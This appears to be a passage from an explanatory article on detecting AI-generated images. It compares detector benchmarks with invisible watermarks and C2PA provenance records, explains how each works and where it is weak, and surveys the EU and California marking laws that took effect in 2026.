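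The best result came from another commercial service, Neural Defend, which caught 98.7% of the fakes it judged and accepted 85.7% of the real images as real, so at least one detector can handle small and difficult pictures. But at those rates, in a collection where one image in ten is fake, only about 43% of the images it flagged would be fake.

Of the later tests, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) most closely resembles the work of a newsroom. The researchers collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for every label, such as a creator's admission or the original of an edited photograph, and nobody used a detector to choose the images. The researchers didn't test commercial detection services such as Hive and AI or Not, so the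 results don't apply directly to them.

Ten conventional detectors, which analyse only the image, caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. All ten had lower balanced accuracy than they had averaged on eight older test sets. The best performer on those older sets fell from 95% to 61%. For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of all 24 systems in the study classified the image as real, so checking an image with several detectors would often have produced the same mistake.

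General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text did better, on average catching 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 6% of the photographs. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If one image in ten were fake, about 81% of the images it flagged would actually be fake, compared with 21% for the average conventional detector. This differs from the earlier judgment of Wu and colleagues that such models were inadequate on their own.

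Part of the general-purpose models' advantage comes from knowledge of the world. When a model called Kimi was given a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, its answer cited the sign's survival of the wildfire, along with irregular letters and flames. The models also use whatever surrounds a picture. Yu and colleagues had two versions of 126 fakes, one as posted and one cropped to the picture itself, and cropping lowered the general-purpose models' average detection rate by 13 percentage points. In one case, GPT classified a picture of a train as fake because of the watermark of the video generator Sora, then classified the same picture as real when the watermark was cropped out. Some of these well-known fakes may also have been in the models' training data, which would make their detection rates higher than they would be on new fakes.

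Partial edits were difficult for every type of system. The researchers tested 20 edited photographs alongside their originals, and in 17 pairs most of the systems accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a report by the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News about a photograph that someone had submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard. AI had removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop, and none of the 24 systems judged both versions correctly.

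## What the test means for watermarks and provenance records

Detectors infer an image's origin from unintentional traces. The Times test showed how easily ordinary changes can hide those traces, and Chenhao Tan expected better generators to eventually stop leaving them. Both problems strengthen the case for marking images at the source, with either a watermark, which is a signal in the picture itself, or a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file. A developer can design a mark to withstand compression and can keep adding it however realistic the generator becomes.

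In July 2023, the month after the Times published its test, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop reliable technical ways to tell people when content was made by AI, such as watermarking. There is no sign that the test prompted the pledge. Srinivasan (2024), in the Brookings Institution guide *Detecting AI fingerprints*, points out that the pledge seemed to leave out text and did not specify the kind of watermark.

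That August, Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* described the failures of detectors and discussed watermarking as a possible alternative. Most of its evidence was about text. Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, and her co-authors had tested 12 text detectors and found that even the best were less than 80% accurate. The article covered image detectors in one sentence, which mentioned "similar inconsistencies". The Times test adds some evidence about images, but it only shows that detectors are fragile, and watermarks could be fragile too. Florian Kerschbaum, a data-security researcher at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that watermarking was one of the few technical options, but that nobody could predict how reliable it would become.

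### How an invisible watermark works

To watermark a picture, software slightly adjusts the colours of small groups of pixels, which creates a kind of barcode that machines can read and most people can't see. A simplified scheme shows how software can read such faint changes. The developer keeps a secret pattern w, which has a value of +1 or −1 for every pixel, in equal numbers. The generator adds a small multiple of this pattern to the brightness of the picture x:

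x′ = x + αw.

To look for the mark, matching software multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the pattern's value at that point, then averages the results over all N pixels:

c = (1/N) Σ wᵢx′ᵢ.

In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so c is close to 0. In a marked picture every pixel also contributes α, because wᵢ × αwᵢ = α, so c is close to α.

Suppose a picture has a million pixels, their brightness (on a scale from 0 to 255) has a standard deviation of 50, and α is 1, which is too small a change to see. Chance variation in c then has a standard deviation of 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, so the mark raises c by 20 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.25, about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million would trigger a false alarm. The developer can calculate this rate from the design of the mark, whereas the maker of a detector has to estimate its false-alarm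 rate from test images.

Adding grain with a standard deviation of 20 would increase the chance variation only to about 0.054. The mark would still be easy to detect, because the software checks for a known pattern. Compression and resizing are more of a problem for this simple scheme, because they discard fine detail or shift pixels out of line with the pattern.

More advanced systems are designed to withstand such changes. Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, uses one machine-learning model to embed the mark and another to find it. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed "tree-ring" watermarks, which hide a pattern in the random static that many image generators gradually refine into a picture. To read the mark, software runs that process backwards and checks the static it recovers. Cropping, blurring and rotation don't easily damage this mark, according to Srinivasan, but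 reading it requires access to the generator.

### How a provenance record works

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft and Adobe. A record can list when and where someone made an image, who published it and how they edited it. It can also leave out the author's name, which matters to photographers working in dangerous places.

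A camera that supports the standard computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The camera puts the hash in the record with the other details, signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and attaches the record and signature to the file. It also attaches a certificate, which identifies the key's owner and contains the matching public key. An AI image generator can do the same, with a record that names the generator as the source.

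Anyone who receives the file can check it with compatible software. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record, which shows whether the image has changed since signing. It then verifies the signature with the public key and checks whether a trusted organisation issued the certificate. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a later viewer can follow the history.

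A valid signature proves that the key's owner vouched for the record and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the scene is what a caption claims, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event just as it signs any other.

### Marks compared with detectors

The three approaches differ most on four points:

| | Detector | Invisible watermark | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|---|
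| Who must cooperate | Nobody | The generator's developer | Makers of cameras, generators and editing software, and the sites that carry the file |
| After copying and compression | The verdict may change | A well-designed mark often survives | Screenshots and many uploads lose the record |
| If the check finds nothing | Weak evidence that the image is real | The image may come from a generator without that mark | Almost no evidence either way |
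| Can it certify a real photograph? | No | Not when only AI generators add it | Yes, if the camera signs it |

The main advantage of detectors is that they work without help from the company whose generator made the image. The Times could run any picture through the five services. Watermark software finds only the marks it was built to find, so a complete check would require trying every developer's software.

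In October 2025, Google's researchers reported that a version of their SynthID watermark for outside partners was still detectable in 99.72% of marked images under the worst of the alterations they tried, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method reached 83.37%. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cautions that these figures come from Google's own testing and do not describe its public checking site.

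Software that looks for a watermark can catch only the fakes that carry it, even if the mark survives 99.72% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 images are fake and that 40 of the fakes carry the mark. At Google's reported rates, the software would flag about 40 fakes and one real image, so nearly 98% of the flagged images would be fake, compared with 31% for AI or Not at its rates in the Chicago study. But the software would miss the other 60 fakes, and an image it didn't flag would still have about a 6% chance of being fake, compared with 10% before the check. The share of fakes that carry a mark is probably lower among pictures made to deceive than among AI pictures in general, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

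C2PA records are most useful for proving that a photograph is real. People already use the existence of AI fakes to dismiss genuine evidence. Tesla's lawyers, for example, argued in court that a real 2016 recording of Elon Musk talking about self-driving cars could have been a deepfake. A low detector score or a missing watermark is weak evidence against such a claim, and a valid signature from a camera is much stronger. A C2PA record could help defend pictures like the photographs of graves in Minab, which AI tools wrongly dismissed, if the record reached the people who doubted them.

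A record could also have described the Times's extended portrait of Joe Biden better than a single score did, because it can list generative fill as one step in the picture's history. A watermark gives less information about partial edits. Google's public checking site reports only whether an image contains a mark, and a positive result means AI probably generated or edited the image. As with the detectors in NewsGuard's audit, a harmless retouch and a fabricated scene could therefore get the same result.

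### Objections and replies

Open models are the hardest problem for watermarking. Anyone can download a generator such as Stable Diffusion and change its software so it adds no mark. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building marks into such models through their training images, which would make the marks harder to switch off. He conceded that it was "sort of too late", because retraining would not remove the unmarked copies already in circulation.

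Provenance records have a different weakness. In *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (June 2025), Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess warned that files easily lose these records when people upload them to social media or convert them to another format. Fact-checkers usually have to work with such copies. Using both watermarks and provenance records would leave a watermark in place when the record is gone. Platforms could also read the record at upload and show its contents to users. Neither measure would help with a real photograph that has lost its record, because it has no AI watermark to find. If signed photographs become common, people may also start to distrust genuine ones that lack a signature.

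TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes research showing that people can remove watermarks or add them to real images. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who led one such study in 2023, suggested that people might have to get used to being unable to flag AI images reliably. His colleague Tom Goldstein thought a system that could "only detect some things" was acceptable because it would still catch less skilled fakery.

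Farid gave a similar reply to Scientific American, saying that watermarking "is not an elimination strategy" but "a mitigation strategy", like a lock on a front door that a determined burglar could still break down. This is a good answer if the aim is to label most of the AI pictures that people share casually. It is less reassuring for a picture desk judging one suspicious photograph during an election or a disaster, because the person who made it may have deliberately avoided marks. Srinivasan also expects watermarks to have limited use in those situations.

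### Marking in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026. Kohli announced the launch on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026), although Rijo dates the opening to 6 October. The site finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Simons reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026) that Apple will follow "soon". Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google limits daily checks and bans bulk checking by software, a compromise between making the tool widely available and protecting the watermark.

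The site carries a warning that it "is not a general AI detector". A result of "not detected" can mean that the image came from a generator without SynthID or that heavy editing damaged the mark. Google advises users to upload the best copy available, because heavy compression makes detection less accurate, and acknowledges that in very rare cases the software detects a mark that isn't there. By May 2026 Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos, but the site does not cover Midjourney, which made the Times's pictures of Musk and the giant. Midjourney may mark its pictures in some other way, but the site would not detect that mark.

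Google has also adopted C2PA records. Its Pixel 10 phones attach one to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app, 9to5Google reports, and its Lens and Circle to Search tools can read them. This makes it easier for ordinary users to check a record if the file still has one.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, the methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

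The duty therefore covers both groups now, but companies don't yet have all the details they need. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the EU is still preparing common technical standards for marking and detection. It gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also describes an exemption for software that only helps with editing and does not substantially change the original. That should keep many lightly retouched images from getting an AI mark, though companies will have to decide what counts as light retouching.

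In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to comply. The code calls for combining several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs are on the list of signatories in the section for AI providers (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney is not on the list, but the legal duty applies to providers whether or not they sign.

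California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, 2 August 2026. The state originally set a start date of 1 January 2026, but a bill the governor signed on 13 October 2025 delayed it, according to the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The date in the headline of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) is wrong by one day. The act applies to publicly accessible generators of images, video or audio with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible label and supply a free tool that detects the provider's own output.

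Later stages of the California law address some of the gaps in voluntary marking. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check whether the content they distribute carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The National Law Review notes that the amended law also covers websites that offer AI models for download. This addresses part of the open-model problem, but not the copies that people already have. Camera makers must let users mark what they capture, but only on devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, so most cameras now in use will remain outside the requirement for years.
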